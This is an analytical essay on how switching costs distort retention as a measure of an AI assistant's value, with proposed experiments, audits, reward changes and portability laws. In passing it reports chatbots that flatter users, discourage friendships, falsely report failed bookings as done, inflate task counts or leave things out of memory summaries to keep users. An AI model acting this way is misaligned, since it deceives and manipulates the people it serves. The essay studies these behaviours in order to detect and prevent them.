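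If moderate switching costs do lower prices, lock-in is less worrying, but retention is still not a reliable measure of value. A user might get a cheap assistant because companies compete hard for people who will find it difficult to leave. If that user stays, the company would still be wrong to conclude that they like its assistant best.

Competition does not necessarily lead companies to make switching easier. Farrell and Klemperer argue that incompatible products are often more profitable, especially for dominant firms, so companies probably choose incompatibility too often.

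Competition also does little to correct problems that users don't notice or don't mind at the time. If people enjoy flattery, a rival has a reason to flatter them too. A companion chatbot competes for its users' time with their friends as well as with other chatbots. Rivalry between companies doesn't protect those friendships if every company gains when its users spend less time with people.

### Switching between assistants in 2026

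The market for AI assistants is fairly competitive when users first choose one. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. Zou works at Profound, a company that helps brands appear in AI answers. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% regularly relied on different assistants for different tasks.

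Some of that looks like people choosing what works best. Claude was the main assistant for 33% of people's coding, almost five times its overall share. Of the groups Zou compared, Claude's main users gave the highest average rating, 4.0 out of 5, to how well their assistant suited them as a reason for choosing it. They also gave the lowest to habit, but it was still 3.3. Gemini's main users gave the lowest rating to switching costs, 2.9. So habit and switching costs seem to have played a noticeable part alongside quality in every group.

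We can't tell from people's own explanations how much each reason matters, though, and Zou leaves open whether switching depends more on fit or on habit. The survey was also done only once, so it can't show whether people find it harder to leave the longer they stay. People can easily try a second assistant because they don't have to give up the first. That makes retention harder to interpret, since someone who uses ChatGPT every day and opens Gemini once on day 30 counts as retained by both.

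Competition also depends on what users know. Roughly 60% of those surveyed didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. They may know even less about whether they could take their history elsewhere, since most people have no reason to check until they want to leave.

Businesses that buy access to models can move much faster. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers send requests to many companies' models. The closed models of four leading American companies handled 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in one week of January 2026, but 23% in one week of July. One startup, Lindy, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

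This is the most recent large shift on record. Those four companies' weekly traffic on OpenRouter almost tripled over the same six months, from 4.6 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion, but other models grew much faster. The shift therefore doesn't mean that customers were abandoning the four companies. OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so its figures show how quickly use can shift when switching costs are low. Consumers with a long history in one assistant may behave quite differently.

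### Whether AI agents will do the moving

AI agents may soon make leaving easier for everyone. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) point out in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that people stay with a bank or a payroll system largely because moving is a hassle. Someone has to transfer the old records, redirect regular payments and tell everyone affected. An agent could do all of this, because it is easy to check whether the data arrived and the payments went through. It could also run the old and new systems side by side until the new one worked. Marro and Torr expect agents to also make it easier to use several services at once.

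This would help a user like Ben, whose assistant has no export button. An agent could open his notes one by one and copy them into the rival. If he then chose to stay, that would be much better evidence that the assistant suited him.

But agents can move only what they can access. Catalini and colleagues expect lock-in to last where a company holds a history that users can't export, or where other people won't switch. An agent could give Mei's old letters to a rival assistant, which might learn her style from them. But it couldn't copy what her present assistant has learned from a year of corrections if the company keeps that hidden, and it couldn't make Ana's colleagues leave their shared workspace.

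Companies can also try to keep agents out. Marro and Torr describe a Cloudflare tool that sends suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages full of nonsense. Catalini and colleagues expect platforms to start requiring proof that a human is present, and think much will depend on whether the law treats a person's agent as the person or as a bot.

The agents may not be neutral either. Marro and Torr warn that the agents' makers could favour services they have commercial deals with. If Ben's agent came from the same company as his assistant, that company would have little reason to make the agent good at helping him leave. An agent from another company would avoid that conflict. But after a year of handling his email and shopping, it would have a history that he might find even harder to move than his notes.

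## Measuring whether users stay by choice

To find out which users would leave if they easily could, a company can give some of them a free way to leave and count how many take it. It can do this without waiting for AI agents. Surveying current users is cheaper but can lead to the wrong conclusion.

### Who is missing from a survey

People who dislike a product are more likely to leave it, so those who remain rate it more highly than the whole original group would. Statisticians call this survivorship bias.

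Suppose 100 people use an assistant. Half of them love it and rate it 9 out of 10, and the other half rate it 5. An update then makes the assistant one point worse for everybody, and 40 of the less enthusiastic users leave:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts still using it | 50, rating it 9 | 50, rating it 8 |
| Others still using it | 50, rating it 5 | 10, rating it 4 |
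| Average rating, current users | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Average rating, all 100 people | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The average among current users goes up, although every one of them thinks the assistant has got worse.

The problem would show up in retention here, which falls to 60%. But if those 40 people couldn't leave because years of their work were stuck in the assistant, retention would stay at 100%, and the problem would show up in the survey instead, as an average of 6. A company should therefore look at both. Even then it could draw the wrong conclusion, because if it later added an export button and the 40 left, the average would rise from 6 to 7.3 without the assistant getting any better at its job.

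A better survey would take a random sample of everyone who signed up, including people who have left. Former users have little reason to reply, so the company may have to pay them.

Retention metrics can also leave out people who never joined. In *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026) randomly assigned offers of trial subscriptions to 1.4 million readers who reached the paywall of a large European newspaper. Some trials became paid subscriptions unless the reader cancelled, while others ended unless the reader renewed. Among readers who took a trial, those with auto-renewal were 13 times as likely to stay on as paying subscribers for at least a month.

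Among everyone who saw an offer, auto-renewal reduced the number of people who ever subscribed by 23%. Many readers declined the auto-renewing trial, and those who declined the trial without auto-renewal were far more likely to buy a different subscription later. Comparing only the readers who took a trial makes auto-renewal look successful because it leaves out the readers who declined either kind.

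### Making it free to leave

To find out how many users are locked in, a company needs to change the cost of leaving and nothing else. Suppose it takes 30,000 people who have used its assistant for at least six months and puts them at random into three equal groups. One group gets nothing. Another gets a message reminding them that they can switch to a rival. The third gets the same message and a tool that moves their notes, settings and history to any rival for free, and back again if they change their minds. Three months later, the company checks who still uses its assistant as their main one:

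| Group | Still using it as their main assistant |
|---|---|
| No message | 90% |
| Reminder only | 87% |
| Reminder and free transfer | 78% |

The message alone makes 3% of users leave. They could have left before on the same terms, but apparently hadn't thought about it. The free transfer makes another 9% leave, and these users were locked in. In the reminder group, 87% of users stayed, so about a tenth of those who stayed (9 ÷ 87) were locked in. With 10,000 people in each group, chance could plausibly move the 9-point gap by about one point either way.

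The remaining 78% stay even though they could take everything with them, which is good evidence that they prefer this assistant to the alternatives they know about. It doesn't show how much they gain from the assistant, because someone who thinks it slightly better than a rival and someone who couldn't work without it both count as staying.

The people who leave haven't necessarily been harmed, either. Mei would be one of them, although joining hasn't left her worse off.

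The 9% could be too low, because the transfer tool might lose some of a user's history and some users might not trust it. The tool also can't restore friendships that faded because of a companion chatbot, so a person who stays for lack of friends would look like a willing user.

It could also be too high if people leave to try something new and come back a month later. The company should make returning free too, and wait for the novelty to wear off. It should also check which assistant people mainly use, because someone could move their notes to a rival and still open the old app once on day 30.

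Repeating the test on newer users and getting a different result would not be enough to show that lock-in grows over time. People who have stayed for a year differ from people who joined last month, partly because the least satisfied have already left. A cleaner method is to randomly choose which new users get free transfer from the day they sign up, and then follow both groups for a year. However, people who know they can leave may put more into the assistant, so the two groups may use it differently.

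Other tests change only one part of what makes leaving difficult. A company could give half its subscribers a one-click cancel button and leave the other half with the usual process. The difference in retention would show how many people the usual process kept from leaving. The company would need to compare everyone in the two groups, not just those who opened the cancellation page, because an easy button will attract people who would never have started the longer process.

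A third option is to make people choose when their subscription comes up for renewal. Inattentive and indifferent people stay if it renews automatically and leave if it ends automatically, so it is more neutral to ask everyone to click "renew" or "cancel" before they can keep using the product.

### When people have to choose again

Economists have used events that force some people to make a fresh choice. *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (Handel, 2013) examines a major change to the insurance plans at a large firm. Employees who joined in the year that premiums rose had to choose a plan at the new prices. Many of those who had joined a year earlier had comprehensive insurance and would keep it unless they chose another plan.

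The two groups had about 1,500 people each and almost identical demographics, so one would expect them to want similar insurance. But the newer employees were much less likely to have the comprehensive plan, according to Handel's summary in LSE's *nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014). He estimated that inertia cost employees an average of $2,032 a year.

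An insurer that looked at renewals would have concluded that the older employees valued the comprehensive plan at its new price. Handel also found that helping people choose better would substantially worsen adverse selection, in which people who expect high medical bills crowd into the generous plan and push up its price. This problem arises in insurance because what one customer pays depends on how ill the others are, so it isn't a general argument against making switching easier.

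*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) examined what happens to subscriptions when a bank replaces a customer's payment card, as happens to almost everyone. The customer usually has to give each service the new card details, or the subscription lapses. The study followed about 635,000 subscriptions to ten large American services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers. In the two months around a replacement, retention fell by 8 percentage points a month, compared with 2 points in other months.

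Most people had probably cancelled their subscriptions rather than moved them to another card, since their spending on groceries and petrol, which people don't buy by subscription, quickly went back to normal on the new card.

Einav and colleagues then estimated how long people would have stayed if they had reconsidered every month. The ten services differed enormously. Two of them, which the paper calls C and G, would have looked equally healthy on a retention chart:

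| Service | Average months subscribed | If subscribers paid attention every month |
|---|---|---|
| B | 14.2 | 3.9 |
| C | 21.8 | 13.7 |
| G | 23.8 | 20.4 |

G's subscribers mostly wanted to stay. If subscribers had been attentive, C's would have left eight months sooner, and B would have lost nearly three quarters of its subscriber-months.

These figures come from a model in which people stay because they forget to cancel. A second model, in which people pay attention but find it a nuisance to cancel or to type in a new card number, fits the data almost as well. Inertia raises revenue by 87% on average in the first model and by 120% in the second. Einav and colleagues can't tell which is right, though they suspect that inattention matters more.

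Card replacement makes leaving effortless and staying slightly harder, so it isn't a perfectly neutral test. Some people who liked a service may have let it lapse because they didn't want to look for their card. Both models also start with the original subscribers, so they leave out people who foresaw the problem and never signed up.

In the newspaper experiment by Miller and colleagues, readers were 35% less likely to subscribe during the trial period if their offer would renew automatically, which suggests that many of them knew they might forget to cancel. Even so, readers with the auto-renewal offer spent 20% to 38% more days subscribed in the first few months after the trial. The difference disappeared after about a year and later reversed.

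Those extra subscribers barely read the newspaper. Miller and colleagues estimate that a reader prone to inertia has about an 85% chance each month of failing to cancel a subscription they no longer want. If each month is independent, such a reader pays for almost six unwanted months on average (0.85 ÷ 0.15), at a regular price of €34.99 a month.

This kind of inertia distorts some retention metrics more than others. A forgotten subscription raises the share of customers who keep paying, but not the share who are active on day 30. A company that measures activity is therefore less likely to count forgetful customers as retained, but it still can't distinguish Ben from Ana.

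### Taste or switching costs

Without an experiment, it is hard to tell whether customers stay because of switching costs or because they prefer the product. Suppose 60 people use assistant A and 40 use assistant B, and a month later everyone is still using the same one. This would happen if 60 people preferred A, 40 preferred B and switching was effortless. It would also happen if everyone thought the two were equally good but nobody could move their files. In both cases, last month's choice perfectly predicts this month's.

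A temporary offer can help show whether users stay with product A because they prefer it or because switching to product B takes money or effort. If B is free for a month, some of A's users will try it. Those who prefer A should return when the offer ends, while those who stayed because switching was hard will face the same obstacle in going back, and are more likely to stay with B. If a brief offer has lasting effects, past choices probably affect later ones independently of preference.

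This method depends on knowing where people started, but companies' records often begin later. Someone who is using A when the records begin may have picked it at random or may have tried both and settled on A. If an economist treats that first recorded choice as random, some of the person's taste will look like a switching cost. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues found in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* that common shortcuts can throw off estimates of how much past choices matter by a factor of 2 to 2.5, even with fairly long shopping records. They address this by estimating the unknown starting point too.

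Random assignment avoids the problem, because tastes should be the same on average in every group. If a university randomly gave its students A or B for a year and then let them use whichever they liked, any tendency to stick with the one they were given would have to come from having used it.

Even then, the students might have learned to like the assistant they were given. Miller and colleagues checked for this at the newspaper and found that a four-week trial persuaded only about 0.1% of those who took it that the full price was worth paying. That result may not apply to chatbots, since people can grow much fonder of a chatbot than of a newspaper they barely read. A free transfer tool would help distinguish the two cases here too, because students who had come to like A would keep it even if they could take everything to B, while those who had stayed because of their files would leave.

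### Paying people to stop

Free-exit tests compare a product with its rivals. Researchers can test whether people are better off with the product than without it by paying a random group of users to give it up for a while.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues ran an experiment in which people deactivated their Facebook accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. These people spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported higher well-being. After the experiment, they used Facebook much less than before and valued it less.

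The last result is a problem for revealed preference. If people had known how they would feel without Facebook, four weeks away shouldn't have lowered the value they put on it. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may overstate what people gain from it. However, after a month away, people may also have lost the habit or found other things to do, so the lower valuation isn't simply a more accurate one.

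Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, asked over 1,000 American college students about leaving alone and about everyone leaving together. To make the answers matter, they told students that they would later offer a randomly chosen payment for deactivating, but only to those whose earlier answers suggested they would accept it. These are the average values that users put on four weeks of access:

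| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student leaves | $55 | $47 |
| Other participants are also asked to leave, and some do | $39 | $37 |
| All participants on campus leave, including the student | −$24 | −$6 |

A student would need $55 to give up TikTok while their friends kept it, but would pay $24 for the whole campus to give it up. Using only the first figure would overstate TikTok's value by $79 if the right comparison is a campus without it. Users who stayed on an app they wished would go away most often cited the fear of missing out. When asked about a maps app as a check, only 5% of people said they would rather live without it.

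Users disagree a lot, which the averages don't show. About 60% of TikTok's users and 46% of Instagram's would pay for a campus-wide break. The ranking reversed when the researchers simply asked whether users would prefer a world without the platform, with 33% of TikTok's users and 57% of Instagram's saying yes. Students may think differently about a month's break for one campus than about abolishing a platform. The sample leaves out older adults and children.

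The students who would rather nobody used TikTok are locked in under the definition used here, because other people's use has made not using it worse. Offering a free transfer tool to individual students would not detect this, because they would stay while their friends were staying. Researchers would have to randomise the offer by whole campus. Similarly, a company that wanted to know whether Ana's colleagues like their shared AI workspace would have to make the offer to whole teams.

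For chatbots, researchers have mostly given access to new users, as in the six-week student trial of a wellness companion that De Freitas cites. A trial that took a chatbot away from established users would answer a different question, and the earlier made-up scores for Ben and Omar show why it matters:

| User | Gain compared with never joining | Gain compared with leaving now |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 1 | 2 |
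| Omar | 3 | 5 |

A withdrawal trial would overstate the value of both assistants, because it would count the trouble caused by Ben's closed note-taking account and Omar's forgotten bookkeeping skills as a benefit of the product. But an access trial that lasts a few weeks can't measure the effects of a year of use.

Running both could help show whether a chatbot has made people worse at managing without it. It may have done so if established users lose much more when it is withdrawn than new users gain when they get it. People who still use a chatbot after a year are often those who get the most from it. To account for this, researchers could randomise access at the start and, a year later, withdraw it from a random part of the group that got it, including people who had stopped using it.

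A temporary withdrawal is also easier for users than a real exit, because they know they will get their history back. Ben would be annoyed for a month but wouldn't lose his notes. Even a month without a companion chatbot could be distressing, as the reactions to losing GPT-4o suggest. Researchers would therefore need to exclude people at risk and let anyone stop early.

### Asking about alternatives and investment

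Experiments show how many users are locked in, but not which ones. A questionnaire can help identify them if it asks about more than satisfaction. *The Investment Model Scale* (Rusbult, Martz and Agnew, 1998) turned the investment model into a standard questionnaire with separate questions on satisfaction, alternatives, investment and commitment. Before that, researchers had each used their own versions.

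They tested it in three studies, starting with 415 students in dating relationships. Answers within each set correlated well, and the four sets formed separate factors. Scores were moderately related to trust and to how well couples got on, but hardly related to self-esteem or to how much people enjoy thinking, so the questionnaire seems to measure the relationship more than the person. In the third study, the researchers later telephoned participants and found that earlier scores predicted which relationships had lasted.

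It would be easy to adapt to an AI assistant:

| Set of questions | What it measures in couples | A possible statement for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How well the partner meets the person's needs | This assistant does what I need |
| Quality of alternatives | How well friends, another partner or being alone could meet them | A rival, another person or doing it myself would suit me just as well |
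| Investment | What the person would lose if the relationship ended | If I stopped using it, I would lose work or history that matters to me |
| Commitment | Whether the person intends to stay and feels attached | I expect to be using it a year from now |

Ana and Ben would both agree with the last statement. Ana would also agree strongly with the first statement. Ben would be lukewarm about the first but agree strongly with the third. Someone who uses a companion chatbot because they are lonely might be very satisfied with it and have no alternatives. A single survey couldn't show whether the chatbot had caused the loneliness, so the company would have to ask about alternatives when people joined and again later.

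People's answers to the four sets of questions may be less distinct than the sets suggest, since Kim and colleagues found that satisfaction and commitment overlap. The 1998 studies may have found four factors partly because the questions within each set resemble one another. The investment model also predicts commitment less well when the commitment isn't to a person, so an adapted version would need testing before anyone relied on it.

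The free-exit experiment is a good way to test the questionnaire. The company could give everyone the questionnaire first and then offer free transfer to a random half. If the questionnaire works, the offer should cause many more departures among people who report low satisfaction and high investment than among people like Ana. The company could also ask people outright whether they would leave if they could take everything with them. If their answers matched what they did, the company could use that one question in future and run the experiment only occasionally.

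### Testing the chatbot itself

Another approach looks for behaviour that might keep users, without measuring whether it does. The audit of companion apps did this for one moment in a conversation, when the user says goodbye. DarkBench, a set of test prompts for manipulative behaviour in chatbots, has a category called user retention, which mainly checks whether a chatbot presents itself as the user's friend.

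Friendliness is useful to check, but it is a poor test of whether a model acts to keep the user. A chatbot can be friendly because its makers think people enjoy that, and still tell someone to use a rival's free tool. A businesslike chatbot that never mentions the tool would get a better retention score on DarkBench.

A more direct audit would use situations where helping the user makes them less likely to stay. A user might need a feature that costs extra in the chatbot's own app but is free elsewhere, ask a question that a rival can answer and the chatbot can't, or get a complete answer and have no reason to continue. For each situation, the auditors would decide beforehand what a knowledgeable friend with no stake would do, then count how often the chatbot does something else that keeps the user around. They could also check a tutor by testing whether its students can solve problems without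 it.

Even this wouldn't show what the chatbot was aiming at, because an unnecessary follow-up question might be a clumsy attempt to help. Auditors could learn more by keeping the task the same and changing only how likely the user is to leave. In half the conversations, the user would say they are about to cancel, and in the other half, that they have paid for the next two years. If the chatbot criticized competitors or left a job half finished mainly with users who were about to cancel, clumsiness would be a much less likely explanation.

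The auditors should also vary the test users. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained misbehaved only with the few users who rewarded it for doing so. An audit in which every test user is confident and has plenty of friends could miss the people who are easiest for a chatbot to keep.

Audits like these take little enough work to run on every new version, so they are a good way to notice if a model is getting worse. But they test only what the model writes, so a chatbot could pass all of them even if its app has no export button.

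## Changing the reward and making it easier to leave

A company that finds many of its users are locked in can change what it rewards or make leaving easier. In the model of staying and leaving, retention rises with *Q* − *A* + *S*, where *Q* is the product's quality, *A* is the quality of the alternatives and *S* is the switching cost. Changing the reward stops a system from getting credit for raising *S*, but it doesn't help people like Ben, whose notes are already stuck. An export button lowers *S*, which also makes retention a better measure of quality.

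### Rewarding something other than continued use

The simplest change is to stop training on signs of continued use, such as whether the user writes back. Chai's results suggest a company might lose little retention by doing this, since avoiding replies that people disliked improved retention more than training on those signs did. But the change isn't enough if the company still lets return rates influence which version it releases, as OpenAI did with the flattering version called HH.

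Another option is to reward completed tasks. In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. With this reward, Ana's assistant would get credit for checking a contract correctly but not for prolonging the conversation afterwards.

It is hard to decide when a task is complete. If users decide, a chatbot can mislead them. The one Williams and colleagues trained claimed that failed bookings had gone through. A company can check that the ticket exists, but a system could still inflate the count by splitting one job into five. The statement also shows a break reminder with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Someone who wants to stop after a useless hour has no button for that, so a company that counted presses of the second button as successes would overstate them. Completed tasks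 can also add to lock-in, because every note Ben files is a completed task. Companionship has no obvious point at which it is complete.

A company could instead ask people a month later whether they are glad they used the product. This would catch some of the flattery that people enjoy at the time but later regret. But there would be few answers and they would arrive slowly, so engineers would probably train a reward model to predict them, and the chatbot would then learn to produce responses that the model scores highly.

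OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, warns against optimising for immediate approval, but also against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants (quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as the user's decision. A company that rewards predicted endorsement should likewise keep checking its predictions against what people say.

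Even sincere endorsement can mislead if the product has changed what people want. In an example by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender turns a man into a conspiracy theorist, and he would then endorse it. It would help to ask people who left the product, and to compare users with people who were randomly refused access.

Retention could still serve as a check, since a sudden fall may reveal a hidden fault. But a rule that blocks any version with lower retention would favour lock-in. It would have blocked portable memory in the earlier example, although users were better off with it. Investigating large changes in either direction would be wiser, though a team that wants to release its work can abuse this too, by attributing every rise to quality.

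The most direct remedy is to penalise switching costs:

reward = retention − *c* × (measured switching cost)

When the chance of staying, *p*, is 62%, a small increase in *S* raises retention by *p*(1 − *p*), or about 0.24, per unit of *S*. A penalty *c* below this would still leave some reward for trapping people. The gain is never more than 0.25 per unit, so any penalty above 0.25 removes the incentive at every level of retention.

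The company first has to measure the switching cost. It could regularly transfer volunteers' histories to a rival assistant and compare how well the rival does with how well it would do if it had everything the old assistant knew. The penalty should cover only that gap, because penalising memory itself would discourage a useful feature. The company could also penalise replies that disparage a user's friends or hide a free alternative. But a model can learn harmful behaviour that a fixed list leaves out, as when the filtered booking chatbot steered people away from booking instead of lying to them. Similarly, an export tool could work well with the rival used in the test but badly with all the others.

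### What developers say they aim for

In the same August statement, OpenAI said that its goals are aligned with its users' because people whom ChatGPT helps will want to stay subscribed long term. This is plausible, but people like Ben may stay subscribed too. The break reminders that OpenAI introduced that day address session length, and users who take breaks can still be just as locked in.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the company's guidance in October 2026 around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A chatbot that talked someone out of seeing friends would clearly violate this value. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had already ruled out using its models to manipulate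 people or undermine human autonomy, and Mowshowitz found that these red lines had not changed.

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled to. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for working code may not want to learn programming, for example, but Claude should respond differently if they have said they want to improve. Claude can also give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other support.

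By this standard, Omar's reliance on his assistant for bookkeeping is fine as long as he is happy to have stopped doing it himself. The standard also depends on why someone comes back, which you can't tell from a return rate. But in OpenAI's statement, returning is a sign of usefulness. This difference doesn't prove that the two companies build their products differently, since a model's constitution doesn't show which metrics the product teams watch.

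Outsiders can verify only part of this. They can try the export tools and test how a chatbot responds to a user who is about to leave, but they can't see the reward models or the results used to decide on a release. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the spec.

Companies publish some relevant results. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks that included emotional reliance. OpenAI reported that an update made with help from more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its desired behaviour in sensitive conversations. OpenAI defined the desired behaviour itself, and the figure measures what the chatbot wrote, not whether people came to depend on it less. The clearest evidence of what OpenAI selected for came from employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

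### What users can take with them

An assistant stores both the raw history of its conversations with a user and a profile of conclusions drawn from that history, such as that the user is vegetarian or prefers short emails.

Both can usually be copied. Loomba and Leong explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (2026) that chatting almost never changes the underlying model. Instead, the application keeps notes, summaries or old conversations in ordinary storage and sends the relevant ones to the model with each new message. So what Mei's assistant has learned about her style is probably stored as notes, which a company could let her download.

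A newsletter post, Tech and Social Cohesion's *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (2026), describes what users could move in October 2026. Someone who wants to switch can go about it like this:

1. Download the conversations from the old assistant, which most major chatbots allow.
2. Upload the file to Google's or Meta's assistant, both of which accept chat histories from other services.
3. For Claude, bring a summary of the old assistant's memory instead. A user can get one by asking the old assistant to write down what it remembers.

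A raw history contains Mei's corrections, but the new assistant has to work out her style from them again. A summary is quicker to use, but she has to trust the old assistant to write a complete one, and a chatbot rewarded for retention could learn to leave things out. A summary can also carry over mistakes. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery because a friend loves sponge cake. The system concludes that the user no longer has the allergy. Someone who moved only the summary would transfer that error without the conversation that would expose it.

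People may also want to leave some conversations behind. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, users who import their chats can't easily choose which ones, so they may have to bring along a health scare or an argument with a sister, and everything they import falls under the new company's terms, including its rules on training. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, built an open-source tool called Selective Memory that lets users choose. It reads a file exported from ChatGPT or Claude and uses keywords and patterns to flag conversations that may be sensitive, such as those that mention health, money or location. The user decides which conversations to keep and what to black out, then saves a clean file for the new assistant. The tool runs entirely on the user's device.

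CDT calls the tool a demonstration meant to prompt AI companies to act. Most people wouldn't use it yet, because they would have to install the programming language Python and review conversations one at a time. Simple keyword rules will also miss some sensitive details, especially when the danger depends on the place. Tech and Social Cohesion points out that ethnicity or attendance at a protest may be the most dangerous detail in some places. A tool that makes leaving easier can also make private information easier to expose. Tech and Social Cohesion notes that a readable archive on a phone could put its owner at risk at a checkpoint.

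Dorri and Zwick propose giving users the same access to the records as the company has, whether or not they plan to leave. In one of their examples, a user disputes a decision and the provider cites archived conversations that the user has no copy of. Dorri and Zwick also propose designing systems to forget, perhaps by deleting old records after a set time. Forgetting protects privacy and gives people less to lose by leaving, but it destroys records that may be useful to them. Letting users export their records also makes leaving easier, without deleting anything.

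### Whether companies will offer portability

In the model by Chen and colleagues, a single company builds a memory of a user and licenses it to other businesses, which use it to predict what the user wants or to act for them. Letting the user take the memory elsewhere wouldn't change the company's licence income, but it would make leaving more attractive, so the company would have to offer more to keep the user. The company therefore doesn't make the memory portable. It also prefers to keep people unaware that it is building a memory, because people who know may distort what they reveal unless they are paid for the exposure.

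The prediction depends heavily on there being only one company. Google and Meta accept other services' chat files, presumably because they want those services' users, but importing makes it easier to join a company, not to leave it. A company could also offer a good export tool to win over cautious customers, which a model with only one company can't account for. Export of the full profile is a better test of the prediction than importing chats, and companies have much less reason to offer it.

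Their other prediction, that portability can reduce useful memory in the long run, depends on how much the user and the company each do to keep a memory up to date as more businesses use it. If the user is paid nothing and the two sides are equally productive, a simple version of the model is:

new memory = (*u* − λ*n*) + *n*(1 − *n*)

Here *n* is the share of interested businesses that use the memory, *u* is what an accurate memory is worth to the user, and λ is the harm from exposure per use. The bracket is the user's contribution. The rest is the company's, which follows its licence income and peaks when half the businesses buy, because reaching more of them means cutting the price. With *u* and λ both set at 0.3:

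| Businesses using the memory | User's contribution | Company's contribution | New memory | Total net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.165 |
| 60% | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.158 |

In this case, wider use makes each memory more valuable to society, but there is 14% less new memory, and the total benefit falls slightly. In the paper's simulated economy, the theory correctly predicted whether wider use would raise or lower the stock of memory about 86% of the time on average, but did no better than chance in the worst case.

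This argument against switching is weaker than it first appears. The formula counts how many businesses use a memory. If Mei moves hers to a rival and deletes the original, one company uses it before and one afterwards, so her exposure needn't rise. The problem is more serious if portability leads many companies to hold copies. The example also holds *u* fixed, but people might value a memory more if they knew they could keep it. A rise in *u* from 0.3 to 0.36 would bring new memory back to 0.42. Easier divorce did make some newlyweds invest less, but a user who switches companies keeps the portable memory they helped to build.

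A better reason for concern is that companies may spend less on building expensive profiles if rivals can import them for free. Letting companies keep their methods secret while users take the resulting notes with them would reduce this problem, though not remove it.

Chen and colleagues still want governments to require portability, because no company in their model supplies it. They want it combined with transparency and with payments to users that depend on how good the memory is and how widely businesses use it. They also argue that declaring users the owners of their memories would achieve little if users couldn't move them.

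### Which laws affect the cost of leaving

Most of the relevant laws cover one part of a switching cost, and some don't cover switching costs at all:

| Law | Status | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | In force since 2018 | The cost of losing data a person supplied |
| EU Data Act | Applicable since September 2025 | The cost of changing cloud provider |
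| EU Digital Fairness Act | Planned, not yet law | Possibly cancellation and addictive design |
| US Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act | In force since 2010 | The effort of stopping recurring payments |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure and safety |

Article 20 of the GDPR lets people get a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided to a company, and have it sent directly to another company where technically feasible. It applies when the company relies on consent or a contract to process the data. European regulators' guidance treats records of how someone used a service as data they provided, but not the conclusions a company draws from those records. So in Europe, Mei could ask for her letters and corrections, but probably couldn't insist on moving her assistant's description of her style.

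People have other rights over an inferred profile. Loomba and Leong note that the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and lets people have errors corrected, and that California's privacy law counts inferences used to profile someone as personal information. Correcting a profile improves the assistant for people who stay but doesn't make it easier to leave. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can also ask to see the inferences a business has drawn about them, which would be more useful to someone switching assistants.

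The Data Act is the law most clearly aimed at switching costs. It requires cloud providers to remove obstacles to switching and let customers export their data, including data generated by using the service. From January 12, 2027, providers may no longer charge customers for switching. These rules could help a law firm that drafts contracts with a cloud AI service, although the provider can withhold trade secrets and the firm would still have to adjust its prompts for a new model. It is less clear how far the rules apply to consumer chatbots.

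The European Commission planned to propose the Digital Fairness Act at the end of 2026. The act would cover hard-to-cancel subscriptions and addictive design, among other subjects. The European Parliament and the member states would still have to agree to any proposal.

A US appeals court struck down the Federal Trade Commission's "click to cancel" rule in July 2025, days before most of it would have taken effect, because the agency had skipped a required analysis. The 2010 act still requires companies to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. Cancellation rules help people who forget to cancel or give up partway through. They wouldn't help Ben, who could stop paying in one click but would still lose his notes, or anyone attached to a free companion.

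SB 243 specifically covers companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if users might reasonably think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. They must also remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Legislators removed a provision from an earlier version of the bill that would have restricted the use of unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged. The law leaves companies free to reward a chatbot for bringing people back and to prevent users from exporting its memories. China's internet regulator drafted rules in December 2025 that deal more directly with manipulative farewells. They would require a companion service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave.
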